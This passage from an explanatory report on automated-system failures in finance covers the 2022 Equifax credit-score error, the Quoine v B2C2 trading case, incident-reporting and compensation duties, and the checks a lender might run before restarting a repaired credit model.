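The same order covers a fault that spread from Equifax to lenders and their customers. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one, which distorted details such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. Equifax concluded that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more.

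The CFPB says the error ended on 8 April, but Equifax (2022) reported fixing it on 6 April. Equifax also reported that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by 25 points or more. Some of those scores may have been too high, which could have led lenders to approve people for loans they couldn't afford.

Equifax took much longer to tell people about the error than to fix the code. *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans* (Singhal, 2022) reports that the company made its public statement on 2 August, almost four months after the fix. Equifax sent lenders corrected scores and advised consumers who thought the error had affected a decision to ask the lender. But a borrower who received a 15% rate instead of 12% had no way of knowing that a wrong score was the cause.

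Equifax argued that only a small number of people were likely to have received a different decision. A wrong score matters most near a cut-off, but many lenders also use scores to set prices, and Equifax couldn't see all the lenders' rules. The CFPB thought thousands of people may have been offered worse terms.

Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers for correcting their customers' rates. Dozens made corrections and claimed reimbursement, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. This is a sensible way to compensate people, because the lender knows what it charged and Equifax knows the correct score. It works only if each lender has kept the score and rules it used, and reruns its decisions. The available accounts don't establish how many people got money back.

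Equifax was penalized separately. It settled with New York for $725,000 in a case involving about 77,000 residents, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* announced a $470,000 penalty in a case involving about 51,000. Each penalty was about $9 a person, and Pennsylvania's went to the state treasury. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered Equifax's handling of disputes. New York's settlement requires Equifax to check its customers' error reports at least once a week, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*.

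Another error from the same month shows how much longer it can take to correct records than software. Equifax's systems had duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. The company fixed the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. In the process, it found 10,000 more, some perhaps dating back to January 2020.

### Quoine v B2C2, 2020

A firm that finds a wrong automated decision may have no legal right to reverse it. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, concerned Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange that also placed about 98% of the orders meant to keep its own market liquid. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program stopped receiving outside prices and placed no new orders in the market where the cryptocurrency ether was priced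 in bitcoin.

Six days later, hardly any orders were left. Quoine's software wrongly flagged two customers as no longer able to cover their loans and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. The only remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program priced ether at 10 bitcoin whenever it lacked market data, about 250 times the usual price of roughly 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

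B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible", and the court held that this bound the exchange as well as its users. Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the warning was not part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades rested on a mistake. The majority replied that both programs had worked as designed. The customers had been mistaken in assuming that the exchange would function properly, but not about the terms of the trades. For programs that always respond to the same input in the same way, the majority looked at what their programmers knew from when they wrote the code until the contract was made. B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin to keep his program running, not to exploit other people's errors. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance,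 dissented.

That test would be harder to apply to an AI system that has learned to set prices itself, because no programmer chose the price. Until a court decides such a case, firms should write into their contracts when they may cancel an automated trade, how quickly and at what price. Stock exchanges already have rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades, but these are narrow: after Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading, exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

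The lender has the same problem with loans it approves by mistake. It can't demand a $5,000 loan back early because somebody mistyped the cut-off. It can offer lower payments to struggling borrowers and loans to the 30 people it wrongly declined, after checking that their circumstances haven't changed. As a rule, the lender should correct mistakes that hurt customers and absorb the losses from those that favoured them.

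Quoine could also have found its fault sooner. A program that normally placed almost all the orders in a market had placed none for six days. An alarm for missing activity would have caught this within minutes.

### Reporting incidents and compensating customers

Most reporting duties cover serious failures of computer systems, whether or not AI is involved.

| Place | Main duty to report |
|---|---|
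| United States | Banks must notify their federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted their services, or is reasonably likely to |
| European Union | Financial firms must report a major technology incident within four hours of classing it as major and 24 hours of learning of it, with fuller reports later |
| Britain | Firms must tell the FCA about anything it would reasonably expect to know, and immediately if the matter is serious |
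| Singapore | Financial institutions must notify MAS within an hour of discovering a severe and widespread system failure, and explain the cause within 14 days |

The American duty doesn't cover non-bank lenders, and even at a bank, thirty wrong refusals would probably not trigger it. A faulty model can make bad decisions for months without disrupting any service. The AI Act should partly fill this gap in Europe once its high-risk rules apply. Providers will then have to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. Illegal discrimination by a credit model could therefore be reportable, but inaccuracy alone might not be.

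Under Singapore's AI guidelines of October 2026, boards and senior managers should also set up clear internal processes for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times. Internal reporting may matter more in practice than reporting to regulators. For example, a call-centre worker who hears the same complaint from three people who each have two jobs needs to know whom to tell.

Britain has the clearest duty to compensate. Under the Consumer Duty, a firm that finds it has caused retail customers foreseeable harm must act in good faith to put it right, with compensation where appropriate. British banks must also reimburse most people tricked into sending money to scammers, up to £85,000, so a bank that switched off its fraud model would bear much of the cost of the resulting scams. In the EU, firms must tell clients without undue delay when a major technology incident affects the clients'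 financial interests.

American law gives a wrongly declined applicant much less. She can claim damages if the lender discriminated, but has no general right to compensation for an honest error. If a computer fault put the wrong reasons in her letter, the lender has not broken Regulation B as long as it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. It must still correct the letter as soon as possible after discovering the mistake. However, the CFPB treated Equifax's wrong scores as an unfair practice, so a lender that found 300 wrong refusals and did nothing might face a similar accusation.

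### What to show before restarting

No general rule requires an American lender to get a regulator's approval before it restarts a model, so it has to set its own conditions. Someone who didn't write the repair should confirm that:

- the team can explain the cause and reproduce the fault in a copy;
- the repaired system makes the right decision in all 75 affected applications;
- it makes the same decisions as before in 1,000 other recent applications that the fault didn't touch;
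- the new test for multiple payslips runs before every release;
- the kill switch and the fallback still work.

If none of the 1,000 other decisions changes, the lender can be 95% confident that the repair alters fewer than 0.3% of such decisions, or about one a day. The repair could still do harm, so the underwriter should keep reviewing applicants with two jobs for the first three days. The lender expects to approve about 45 of 75 applicants and should stop again if it approves fewer than 32.

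The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model before it is fully validated, if the bank tells those who rely on it about its limitations and restricts its use or monitors it more closely. A bank whose fraud model is down might reasonably restart it the same evening with a partly tested repair and a cap on how many payments it may block. The lender has no such need, since one underwriter can handle the applicants with two jobs until the tests finish.

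Beyond the missed server, the independent review that the SEC required at Knight covered how the firm developed and installed software, whether its financial limits could stop orders automatically, and how staff should respond to incidents. A lender that has had a serious failure should review its response as broadly, including why nobody noticed for three days that payslips were going unread.
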